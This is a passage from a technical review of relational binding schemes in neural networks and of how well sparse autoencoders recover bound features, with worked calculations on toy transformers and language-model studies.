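If a latent for red triangles matches a real conjunction, the model must record in the activation that the colour and the shape belong together. A plain sum of feature vectors can't record such relations, because it is the same whether the duck or the capybara is on top. Wattenberg and Viégas survey schemes that preserve the relation, some decades older than transformers. Even a perfect autoencoder would learn different latents under each scheme. In the formulas below, x contains the features of the animal on top and y those of the animal underneath.

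### Additive binding

In additive binding, the model applies a different fixed matrix to each role before adding:

r = Ax + By

To record which animal is on top, we can apply a matrix A to the top animal's vector and a matrix B to the bottom animal's, then add the results to get a single vector r. Suppose v_duck is (1, 0) and v_capybara is (0, 1), and that A copies its input into the first two of four coordinates and B copies its input into the last two. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0). The two roles can also share coordinates. If A and B are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, Av_duck and Bv_duck are nearly perpendicular, so we can still use the inner product of r with Av_duck to check whether a duck is on top, with a little interference.

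With m features, r is a sparse sum of 2m directions. An ideal sparse autoencoder would find all of them, with one latent for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A list of three items would give three directions for each concept. Wattenberg and Viégas also describe a scheme for trees, in which a parent's vector is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of its two children. If a model repeats this over three levels of branching, each concept has eight possible directions in the bottom row alone.

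Attention does something similar, because each head multiplies the vectors it reads by its own matrices before adding them to the stream. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is inexact, because a head's combined matrix has low rank and so loses some features, and different heads' matrices may not map a feature to nearly perpendicular directions. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that a small trained transformer did learn approximately additive bindings.

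The scheme runs into trouble when one vector has to hold several relations. If a duck is on a capybara and a goose is on an otter, the vector is

A(v_duck + v_goose) + B(v_capybara + v_otter)

This is also the vector for a duck on an otter and a goose on a capybara. The model could use a separate pair of matrices for each relation, but two relations would then need 4m directions.

### Binding by relative size

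A model can also record order in the strengths of two features without giving either one a new direction:

a first, b second: r = 0.7a + 0.3b

b first, a second: r = 0.3a + 0.7b

An attention head could produce these sums directly, since its weights add up to 1 and it can give 0.7 to one position and 0.3 to the other. *Order by Scale* reports evidence of this mechanism in a small attention-only transformer. The model recorded order by relative size, although theoretical work had led researchers to expect different directions, as in additive binding. The paper leaves the search for this mechanism in language models to future work.

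An ideal autoencoder would return the same two latents for both orders, with values of 0.7 and 0.3 in one case and 0.3 and 0.7 in the other. A researcher who records only which latents are active could not tell the two orders apart. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes autoencoders, trained on such a model, in which a latent's value indicates the order.

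An L1 penalty makes this harder. If a and b are perpendicular unit vectors and λ is 0.4, shrinkage turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.5 and 0.1. The order is still readable, but the ratio has more than doubled, and once λ reaches 0.6 the weaker latent's value is zero. The penalty is also lower when each order has its own merged latent, because 0.7a + 0.3b has a length of 0.76, while the values of separate latents add up to 1.

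The scheme also assumes that strength encodes nothing else. If the strength of "duck" can also depend on how prominent ducks are in the text, 0.7 and 0.3 might describe a prominent duck in second place.

### Binding by outer products

The outer product of two vectors is a table that contains every coordinate of x multiplied by every coordinate of y. With the duck as (1, 0) and the capybara as (0, 1), the table for a duck on a capybara has its only 1 in the top right corner, and the table for a capybara on a duck has it in the bottom left. If y is known, one can recover x by multiplying the table by y, since

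(xyᵀ)y = ‖y‖²x

Two relations can also share one table, and the table still records which animal is on which. The sum of the tables for "duck on capybara" and "goose on otter" differs from the sum for "duck on otter" and "goose on capybara".

The difficulty is size. For vectors of 512 dimensions the table has 262,144 entries, which do not fit into a stream of 512 dimensions. A model would have to compress the table with some projection π. If π is linear, the result is

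r = π(xyᵀ) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of the features in x and y. Each ordered pair of features now has its own direction, so m features give up to m² directions, or a million for a thousand features. An ideal autoencoder would have a latent for each pair. If x has three active features and y has four, 12 of these latents are active, compared with seven under additive binding.

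Most of the pairs would be too rare to learn. If two features each occur in their roles once in 10,000 activations, and do so independently, the pair occurs once in 100 million. The 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues used would contain about 80 examples, and a training set of 50 million would probably contain one or none. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". Each part might be common enough to get its own latent, but the combination might not be.

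Some versions of the idea avoid the large table. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) describes representing each item as a vector of random +1s and −1s, and binding two items by multiplying their vectors coordinate by coordinate. For example, if "duck" is (1, 1, −1, −1) and "top" is (1, −1, 1, −1), their product is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying the product by "top" recovers "duck". The product is perpendicular to both vectors, so a probe for the "duck" direction would read zero.

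This product is the same in either order, so multiplying the duck vector by the capybara vector does not record which animal is on top. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023) writes a sum of such pairs with one column for each unordered pair, or 499,500 columns for a thousand features. A model could preserve the order by multiplying each animal's vector by a vector for its role. Multiplying by a fixed vector is linear, so this is additive binding again, with 2m directions.

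There is little evidence that trained models bind by multiplication. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP, a model of images and text. They also cite some signs of outer-product structure in recurrent networks, an older type of sequence model. *Attention as Binding* (2025) compares the rotations that many transformers use to encode position with operations from this literature, but this analogy between architectures cannot show what a trained model has learned.

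### Identifier vectors

A model can also spread a relation over several token positions. If the vectors for "Alice" and "France" contain matching marks, a later layer can read the mark on "Alice" and find the country with the same mark. Each mark works like a record number in a database, linking two entries without needing to describe either of them.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence for such marks, which they call binding IDs. A typical prompt places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, naming only the countries, and then asks which city one of them lives in. Their hypothesis for pair k is

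vector at the person e = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

vector at the country a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The first term depends only on the person or country, and the second only on the pair.

Researchers gave LLaMA-30B prompts that said which country each of two people lived in. When they replaced the activations at one country with those at the corresponding country in another prompt, the model answered as if the person lived in the new country, and its answer about the other person did not change. They also swapped the position encodings of the two people, and then of the two countries. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply matching people to countries by token position.

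To test the formula, they estimated b_E(1) − b_E(0) and b_A(1) − b_A(0) as average differences over 500 samples, then used these differences to exchange the identifiers. The percentages below are the accuracy of the model's answers, scored against the original text:

| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' identifiers | 0% | 3% |
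| Exchange the people's identifiers | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of identifiers reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher. This is much stronger evidence than a probe would give, because the swaps changed the model's answers.

The identifiers also worked across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt removed them from prompts with three people and three countries, which lowered accuracy to about chance, and then added differences estimated from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 80% with identifiers from a task about fruit, 71% with those from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% with those from short biographies, compared with 88% for the prompt's own task. The exchanges worked in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and more reliably as the models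 grew. But in one question-answering task, the model bound the items more directly instead of using this mechanism.

Their interventions changed the vectors at all layers together and, for each person, included the token after the name. An autoencoder trained at one layer and one position may therefore recover only part of an identifier.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that an autoencoder may find no useful signal. A later layer only needs to compare two identifiers, for example by checking whether A_id t₁ ≈ A_id t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the two vectors and A_id is a matrix that extracts the identifier. The identifiers could therefore be effectively random in each text, as long as different pairs had clearly different ones. In support of this, Feng and Steinhardt found that many combinations of identifiers also worked as identifiers, and that the model confused two pairs only when their identifiers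 were close together.

The averages are evidence against the extreme version, at least for these prompts. If identifiers were random in each text, averaging over 500 samples would have cancelled them, and adding the average would have had no effect. The first pair in one text must therefore have had much the same identifier as the first pair in another. An ideal autoencoder could have a latent for "belongs to the first pair". The passages that activate it would contain unrelated people and countries, so the usual labelling procedure could easily miss what they share.

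### Later evidence on how models retrieve bound items

Later studies of entity binding mostly describe models retrieving entities by the order of their groups. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model finds that pie is in the second group and retrieves the person from that group. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of position encodings, because an identifier can mean "second group" and still work after its vector has moved to a different token position.

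Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that order explains much less when the list is long. They tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts designed so that three possible mechanisms predict different answers. In the original prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

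They copied the residual-stream vector at the last token of the second prompt into the original one, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer:

- If the vector contains the group's place in the list, the model should answer "jam", from the second group of the original prompt.
- If it contains the name in the question, the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
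- If it contains a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie". They call this the reflexive mechanism.

With 20 groups, a group's place in the list controlled the answer mainly when the group was near the beginning or end. In the middle, place accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour. The model often chose a group near the right one, which suggests that its signal for place was blurred. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for some of this. A model combining all three mechanisms reproduced the language model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement, and it also worked on longer texts with ordinary prose between the groups.

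The reflexive mechanism makes sense because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a person whose vector contains it. The model first has to fetch a pointer to Tim from the vector at "tea". In the example, the model could also have answered "pie" because the copied vector already contained that answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate test to establish that the pointer exists.

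These results indicate that the vector at the last token can contain an imprecise position in the list, a name and a pointer all at once, rather than a single clean identifier. If these occupy separate directions, an ideal autoencoder should return latents for each. The latent for the pointer to "pie" might then look like a second "pie" latent, although it would be used to locate a word earlier in the text.

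### Duplicated features and hidden relations

Wattenberg and Viégas predict from these schemes that a dictionary could mislead in two ways. The first is feature multiplicity, where a concept appears as several latents because the model has encoded it in several roles. The second, which they call dark matter, is relational information that the dictionary does not show because the directions encoding it are too rare to learn or have no meaning of their own.

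Simple algebra gives 2m directions under additive binding and m² under outer products. Wattenberg and Viégas claim that dictionary learning would recover the 2m directions, but this assumes an idealised case in which the features occur independently and rarely and A is a random matrix. Whether language models resemble this case is conjecture, and Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural.

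The examples found in existing dictionaries are suggestive but have other explanations. Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry. Outer products would produce such latents, but so would feature splitting, even without any binding in the model.

Wattenberg and Viégas propose a better test for echo features. If the same matrix turns the directions of many latents into those of their suspected echoes, the duplicates probably come from a common mechanism. The matrix has to work on pairs left out of the fit, because an unrestricted matrix in an n-dimensional stream can map any n linearly independent directions exactly onto any n others. With 512 dimensions, even 512 randomly matched pairs would fit perfectly.

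Hidden relations are harder to find because the dictionary has no latent for them. One sign would be that the model correctly answers questions about who did what in two versions of a sentence with the roles swapped, while its latents are the same for both. The researcher would have to compare the latents' values as well as which latents are active, at every position where the relation could be stored.

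### Directions that predict and directions that control

Echo features could also explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with a layer that adds information about the previous token to each vector:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

If v is the direction for toxic content, the new vector can contain v from the current word and Av from the previous one. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless word such as "the". The component along v never varies there, so the probe learns the direction Av.

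Now suppose that the toxicity of the model's next word depends on

0.9⟨t′, v⟩ + 0.1⟨t′, Av⟩

The weights are invented, but they show how large the gap could be. At "the", the probe predicts the differences between prompts well. If the two directions are perpendicular, subtracting one unit of Av lowers the result by only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for one unit of v.

Four studies cited by Wattenberg and Viégas found this gap between the best directions for predicting and steering, but the echo-feature explanation is conjectural. The gap could also arise without echo features, because a probe can pick up a property that correlates with the behaviour but that the model never uses. In either case, a latent that predicts a behaviour well still needs an intervention test. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, observes that evaluations of sparse autoencoders rely mostly on correlations,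 which would not reveal the problem.

### PolySAE

If models do give combinations their own directions, one response is to change the decoder. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but let the decoder add products of latent values:

x̂ = b_d + Σ fᵢdᵢ + c₂ Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + c₃ Σ fᵢfⱼf_k dᵢⱼ_k

Here dᵢⱼ is a direction for a pair of latents, dᵢⱼₖ is one for a triple, and the autoencoder learns the weights c₂ and c₃. In the paper's main example, a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent are both active on "Starbucks". The product of their activations adds a third direction for the brand, which would otherwise need its own latent. The product is zero when either latent is inactive.

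With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own weights. The decoder therefore computes a few weighted sums of the latent values, typically about 64, squares them and maps the squares back to the activation. For GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% to the number of parameters. If two latents have values f₁ and f₂, squaring u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ gives the term 2u₁u₂f₁f₂, which contains their product. The square also contains f₁² and f₂², so the extra terms can change what a latent contributes even when it is active alone.

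Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary autoencoders on four models with up to 2 billion parameters, using TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions. They classified texts with the single best latent for each property. PolySAE's mean F1 score over six tasks was higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 12.3 points and by about 8 on average. The gains were smallest on Gemma 2 2B, where some tasks got worse. With BatchTopK, for example, the score for classifying the sentiment of product reviews fell from 71.1 to 56.4.

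The reconstruction results give less support to the idea that activations contain many such products. PolySAE could match an ordinary autoencoder by setting c₂ and c₃ to zero, yet its squared error was higher in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in only three. The differences were small and could come from the optimisation, but if an ordinary decoder missed a lot of product structure, the new terms should have reduced the error more consistently.

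Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the strongest interactions were simply between latents that are often active together. Interaction strength had a correlation of 0.06 with the frequency of joint activity, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's latents. Covariance is itself a measure of joint activity, so it should correlate with that frequency. The 0.06 shows that the interaction strengths don't simply copy the frequencies, but noise would also have a low correlation. GPT-4o-mini scored 8,550 of 70,000 interactions (12%) above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. That percentage would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for randomly matched pairs.

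A steering test on GPT-2 added dᵢ + dⱼ to the stream for 27 combined concepts, such as "Canada" and "oil" for the Keystone pipeline. The expected word moved up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases, and PolySAE's directions did better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of the 27 concepts. This suggests that PolySAE learned better directions for the single latents, dᵢ and dⱼ. The test did not use the product directions dᵢⱼ, so it cannot show that they affect the model.

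PolySAE also does not solve the binding problem by itself. The product of "duck" and "capybara" is the same in either order. If a scene has a red circle and a blue square, all four latents are active, so the decoder adds the product of "red" and "square" as well as the product of "red" and "circle". Any decoder gives the same output for the same latent values, so it can distinguish this scene from one with a red square and a blue circle only if the encoder gives them different latent values. The products can, however, represent a conjunction's extra direction without a separate latent, which would make the dictionary smaller and its parts easier to recognise.

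## What sparse autoencoders recover in networks with known bindings

The binding schemes predict different latents, but nobody knows for certain which scheme a language model uses. With a small network trained on an artificial task, researchers can first work out how it binds and then check what an autoencoder finds. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* does this for a transformer that looks up facts. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a project write-up with the same task and main figures, gives the details.

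### A transformer that looks up facts

The transformer has two layers with two attention heads each, no MLPs and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, and each fact consists of an entity, a relation, a value and a comma. A query follows, made up of a relation, an entity and a question mark. In words, a prompt might read

Alice lives-in Paris, Bob lives-in London, Alice works-in Rome, … lives-in Alice ?

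and the correct answer is "Paris". The query reverses the order of entity and relation, so the model cannot simply find an earlier copy of the last two tokens and repeat what came next. The researchers trained the model on 16 million prompts, until it answered every validation and test prompt correctly, and analysed it on 8,000 held-out prompts.

The model assembles each fact at the comma that follows it. Before the first layer, a linear probe on the comma's vector predicts the value with 1.13% accuracy, about chance for 100 possible values. The first layer's two heads then copy different information to the comma. A probe on head 0's output identifies the combination of entity and relation with 100% accuracy but cannot identify the value, which a probe on head 1's output identifies with 100% accuracy. In the write-up, the combination of entity and relation is called the address, and the value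 is called the payload. At the question mark, head 0 collects the query's entity and relation, which a probe also identifies with 100% accuracy.

Perfect probe accuracy doesn't reveal how the head combines entity and relation. It could have learned 1,000 unrelated vectors, one for each combination in the data. To find out, the researchers averaged head 0's output over all commas with the same entity and relation, and compared the 1,000 averages with the formula

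address(entity, relation) ≈ μ + u_entity + v_relation

where μ is the same for every address. The formula explains 99.8% of the variance between the averages, and the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted address is never below 0.992. If there are 100 entities and 10 relations, the same formula would explain only about 11% of the variance of 1,000 unrelated vectors, so the fit is far better than chance. An ordinary decoder can therefore reconstruct the address without the product terms that Koromilas and colleagues add.

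The architecture makes this result less surprising, because a first-layer head can only add up transformed token embeddings. If it always gives one fixed attention weight to the entity's token and another to the relation's token, its output has exactly this additive form. The close fit mainly shows that the attention weights hardly depend on which entity and relation are present. A network with an MLP before this point could have built a separate vector for each combination much more easily.

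An additive address is enough to find the right fact. The second layer compares a query vector at the question mark with a key vector at each comma, and it attends most to the comma with the largest inner product. Suppose a matching entity and a matching relation each add 1 to the inner product. If the question is where Alice lives, the comma after "Alice lives-in Paris" gets 2, the commas after Bob's home and Alice's workplace get 1 each, and those after unrelated facts get 0. The model can therefore retrieve "Paris" without a feature for the combination of Alice and lives-in.

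In the trained network, both second-layer heads gave the correct comma the largest inner product in every test prompt, by an average margin of about 103. Attention weights grow exponentially with the inner product, so this margin gives the correct comma nearly all the weight, even after the usual division by the square root of the head's dimension. When one head's query was paired with the other head's keys, the correct comma had the largest inner product only about as often as expected by chance.

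To test whether the address controls retrieval, the researchers copied an address that matched the query onto the comma of a different fact, the distractor. The prompt then had two matching addresses, and the model became uncertain between the two values. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the distractor's value. On average, the distractor's value went from scoring 24.46 below the original value to scoring 24.49 above it, and a gap of 24 corresponds to odds of more than ten billion to one. This near-perfect symmetry would be expected if the two facts had exchanged roles.

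This patch replaced the whole output of head 0. It confirms that the output selects the fact, but it does not test the additive formula. One could test the formula by patching in a vector computed as μ + u_entity + v_relation and checking whether it selects the fact as well as a recorded address does.

### What the autoencoders found

The researchers trained two BatchTopK autoencoders, which share a budget of active latents across a batch, using only the vectors at commas. They trained one on the output of head 0, which contains only the address, and the other on the residual stream after the first layer, which contains both the address and the payload. Each autoencoder had 1,024 latents and a budget of k = 8 active latents per vector. After a million training steps, they explained about 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, respectively. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports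 that the reconstructions preserved the model's full accuracy on the task.

To measure what individual latents had recovered, the researchers took each entity in turn, selected the latent that best identified it, and averaged the F1 scores of the selected latents. They did the same for relations, values and whole addresses:

| What the latent should identify | Place | Mean best F1 |
|---|---|---|
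| Entity | Output of head 0 | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of head 0 | 0.778 |
| Value (payload) | Residual stream | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together (address) | Residual stream | 0.195 |

The write-up contrasts the 0.195 with the 100% accuracy of a linear probe that reads the joint address from the same vectors. It describes the gap as a small example, though not a full case, of what Wattenberg and Viégas call dark matter. The ICML abstract also concludes that the autoencoders do not recover the joint address as clean individual features.

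### What a factored code scores on the address

The conclusion is literally correct, but a low joint score is also what a perfect dictionary would get. Suppose the autoencoder had learned one latent for each entity and one for each relation, which are the parts from which the model builds the address. The latent for Alice is then active on every fact about her. As a detector of "Alice lives-in", it finds all the right facts, so its recall is 1. But if Alice occurs equally often with ten relations, only a tenth of the facts on which the latent is active are the right ones, so its precision is 0.1. Its F1 score is

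2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.18

The latent for "lives-in" is active on facts about all 100 entities and scores even lower, at 0.02. The best single latent in this perfect dictionary would therefore score 0.18 on the address, almost the same as the trained autoencoder's 0.195.

The calculation assumes 100 entities and 10 relations, all equally frequent. The write-up doesn't state these counts or the frequencies, but the counts are the natural reading of its 1,000 entity-relation pairs and 100 possible values. Unequal frequencies would probably matter little. If five relations each made up 15% of Alice's facts and the other five 5% each, her latent's average score would be 0.178. The split between entities and relations matters more. With 50 entities and 20 relations, a perfect factored code would score 0.095, and 0.195 would be harder to interpret.

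A score of 0.195 doesn't show that the autoencoder factored the address correctly, either. A latent that is active for only five of Alice's ten relations would score 0.33 on each of those five addresses. One that is active on every fact about Alice and every fact about Bob would score 0.095. A dictionary with a mixture of such faults could also average 0.195.

The separate scores for entity and relation are more informative, because different codes give very different results:

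| Hypothetical code | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | Address F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per entity and one per relation | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| One latent per address | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1 |
| One latent that is always active | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.002 |

At the output of head 0, the trained autoencoder scored 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations. A dictionary with only address latents could not score this high, so the autoencoder separated the two factors to a considerable extent. But both scores are well below 1, which is better evidence of a problem than the joint score is. The task should also have been fairly easy. On the same assumption, 100 entities, 10 relations and 100 values need 210 directions, and the stream has 256 dimensions, so the model doesn't need superposition.

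An F1 score of 0.585 could come from two faults. If an entity's best latent is active only on facts about that entity, it must be inactive on about 59% of them, which suggests that the autoencoder has split the entity among several latents. If the latent is active on all facts about the entity, about 59% of the facts that activate it must be about something else, which suggests that several entities share it. Separate precision and recall scores would distinguish these cases.

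The comparison with the probe is also uneven, because the probe learns from labels and can use every coordinate of the vector, while the F1 score is based on only one latent, which the autoencoder learned without labels. Since the transformer still solves the task when it runs on the reconstructions, the active latents together must preserve the address. A fairer test would count an address as present when its entity latent and relation latent are both active, so that a perfect factored code would score 1.

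### More active latents than factors

The autoencoder's bias b_d can represent μ, so the latents only need to represent the two factors that vary in the address, the entity and the relation. The residual stream adds the value, and possibly the comma's position in the prompt. A budget of eight active latents is therefore at least twice what the autoencoder needs for either the address or the residual stream. BatchTopK doesn't penalize active latents within the budget, so the autoencoder can use the extra ones to reduce small remaining errors, or divide one entity's direction among several latents, each of which would then identify the entity poorly.

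The loss does not favour the factored code. If the address is exactly additive, 110 latents can reconstruct every address with two active at a time, and 1,000 latents, one for each address, can do it with one active at a time. Both dictionaries fit within 1,024 latents and a budget of eight active latents, and both have zero error. An L1 penalty would favour the address latents, for the same reason that it favours merging two features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports an experiment on this problem, in which autoencoders trained with a penalty on the latents' values learned composed features from a toy model with two hidden dimensions.

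In the residual stream, one latent for each address and one for each value would take 1,100 latents, slightly more than the autoencoder had, so no dictionary of its size could have scored perfectly on both. To test how much k and dictionary size matter, the researchers could repeat the training with k = 2 and about 110 latents at the head's output, and with k = 3 and about 210 latents in the residual stream.

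The surplus of active latents applied to values too, so it doesn't explain why the autoencoder recovered them so well. One possible reason is that head 1 adds a longer vector to the stream than head 0 does. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) observed that autoencoders tend to learn features of larger magnitude, and they reproduced this in toy models. Comparing the lengths of the two heads' outputs would be a simple check.

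### A latent whose value records order

An F1 score based on whether a latent is active can also miss information in the latent's value. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* studies a transformer where this matters. The transformer copies an ordered pair of tokens and records their order in the relative strengths of the tokens' directions, the mechanism that *Order by Scale* describes.

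In one autoencoder, the value of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second. For 98% of latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Scaling the highly correlated latent made the model swap 49.8% of all outputs, and 77.8% of those where the latent was active. Because scaling the latent changed the outputs, this is stronger evidence than the correlation alone.

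Multiplying an inactive latent leaves it at zero, so all the swaps must have occurred on inputs where the latent was active. The two percentages then imply that it was active on about 64% of inputs, which makes it a dense latent by Sun and colleagues' threshold of 10% of tokens. Discarding dense latents as noise would have removed a latent that affects the order of half the model's outputs.

It is not obvious how a single latent can do this, because a latent always adds the same direction. Changing "duck, goose" into "goose, duck" requires weakening "duck" and strengthening "goose", which is a different direction from the one needed to swap "otter, capybara".

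A possible explanation is that attention copies information about position along with the tokens. Suppose the model attends to the first token with weight A and to the second with weight 1 − A. If p₁ and p₂ are what the two positions contribute, the vector then also contains

A p₁ + (1 − A) p₂ = p₂ + A(p₁ − p₂)

The direction p₁ − p₂ is the same for every pair of tokens, and its strength is the attention weight A. A latent along this direction could track the attention weights and influence the order of many pairs. Order would then have its own direction as well as affecting the relative sizes of the tokens. Researchers could test this by removing p₁ − p₂ and checking whether the model still copies pairs in the right order.

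### Evidence from language models

Both toy networks are much simpler than language models. They consist only of attention layers, and each performs a single artificial task. In the fact-lookup network, each comma also corresponds to exactly one fact, so the autoencoder never has to handle two relations in the same vector.

The network's addresses also differ from the identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models. An address contains the entity and relation themselves, whereas the identifiers cannot depend on a particular person or country, because they partly carried over from one task to another. The address is closer to the lexical mechanism of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which the model searches for the name in the question. Whether an autoencoder recovers addresses is therefore weak evidence of whether it would recover identifiers.

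Additive binding seems to occur in language models, but the fit is looser. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the vector at the full stop with a formula that gives each word a vector, combines it with a vector for its role and applies a learned linear map. With only three fixed roles, this is equivalent to additive binding with one matrix each for subject, verb and object.

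The formula explained over 60% of the variance in each of three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. It explained over 90% in three embedding models, which produce vectors meant to represent whole texts. Only the three words change between these sentences, so the remaining variance must come from interactions between the words or from an imperfect fit. In the fact-lookup network, only 0.2% of the variance between the average addresses remained unexplained. If much of the remainder in language models comes from interactions, an autoencoder would need extra latents to represent them, or would leave them in its reconstruction error.

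Zhang and McCoy also constructed sparse autoencoders from the fitted formula and report that these performed comparably to ordinary ones. This result is consistent with trained latents representing words in particular roles, but two autoencoders can perform equally well with different latents.

Interventions provide stronger evidence that language models use such roles. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted the same kind of formula to seven language models. They describe editing the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, after which the network behaves as if its input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for new combinations, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence when the fitting data contained that word only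 in other roles. This addresses the main worry about testing for echo features, that a flexible enough mapping can match any pairs it was fitted to.

Additive binding may be less adequate when a model retrieves facts it learned in training. *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear* finds that linear composition generalises only imperfectly when GPT-J recalls attributes such as the colour of a banana. Combinations that the model retrieves accurately generalise better than those it retrieves incorrectly or with low confidence.

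Makelov and colleagues tested autoencoders directly on a language task with known variables. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". For the outputs of the attention heads involved, Makelov and colleagues used the approximation

activation ≈ average + u_recipient + u_giver + u_order

Here u_order depends on whether the recipient's name comes first in the sentence. The name Mary has one vector as the recipient and another as the giver, as under additive binding. Makelov and colleagues estimated each vector by averaging the activations of all prompts with the corresponding property and subtracting the overall average.

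They then used this labelled dictionary as a standard for sparse autoencoders. One test was whether changing a few latents could edit a property, for example to change the recipient from Mary to Mike. An autoencoder can pass this test without having exactly one latent for each name. Some autoencoders trained on prompts from the task allowed edits about as effective as those with the labelled dictionary. Autoencoders trained on general web text also contained interpretable latents for the task, but the claim about equally effective edits covers only the task-specific ones. The same test would suit the fact-lookup network, because it would not penalize a dictionary for factoring the address.

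Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found that groups of latents that activate together captured concepts and relations more fully than individual latents did. Most concept groups appeared from the first layer onwards, while groups for more abstract relations were concentrated in later layers. Combining a concept group with a relation group changed the model's answer to match both. If a language model's dictionary represents a concept with several latents, the F1 score of the best single latent will understate what the dictionary recovered.

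## Testing recovery with known features and random controls

The fact-lookup network needed only a few hundred directions, and the researchers still had to infer from its activations how it represented each fact. Researchers can skip that inference by generating artificial activations from a list of directions they choose. They train the autoencoder on the activations alone, then compare its dictionary with the list. No such list exists for a language model, but researchers can replace part of the autoencoder or of the model with random numbers. If a score hardly falls, the score did not depend much on what that part had learned.

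### Building activations and scoring a dictionary

To make each artificial activation, a program randomly chooses which features are active, assigns each a strength, and sums their directions weighted by these strengths. These activations satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so if an autoencoder fails on them, the cause cannot be that the hypothesis is false.

In the simplest version, features are active independently. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also generates related features. It draws one number per feature from a bell curve and activates the feature if its number exceeds a threshold. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean, for example, makes a feature active about 2.3% of the time. If the numbers for "beach" and "sea" tend to be high together, the two features occur together more often than chance, but each keeps its overall frequency.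 To create a hierarchy, the benchmark sets a child feature to zero whenever its parent is inactive.

One way to score the dictionary is to pair each latent's direction with a different feature's direction so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then average over the pairs. A simpler version takes the nearest latent for each feature, but this doesn't penalise duplicates or latents that match no feature. Both scores should be compared with chance. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given feature, so a score of 0.35 would be no better than chance.

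The other score, firing F1, measures how closely the activations where a latent fires match those that contain its matched feature. A dictionary can do well on one score and worse on the other. Suppose absorption stops a parent latent from firing on a fifth of the activations that contain its feature and leaves its direction correct. Its cosine similarity is 1, but its recall is 0.8 and, with perfect precision, its F1 is 0.89.

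### When sparse recovery is possible

Suppose first that the dictionary is known and the only question is which features are active in one activation. Two codes with at most k active features each can differ in at most 2k entries. They produce the same activation only if some combination of up to 2k directions adds up to zero. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the standard condition that rules this out, called restricted isometry. For every list of values h with at most 2k nonzero entries,

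(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

The columns of W are the directions, and δ is a number below 1. Two nearly parallel directions violate the condition, because if h is 1 for one of them, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere, its squared length is 2 but Wh is almost zero. So recovery is easier when few features are active and their directions are not too similar.

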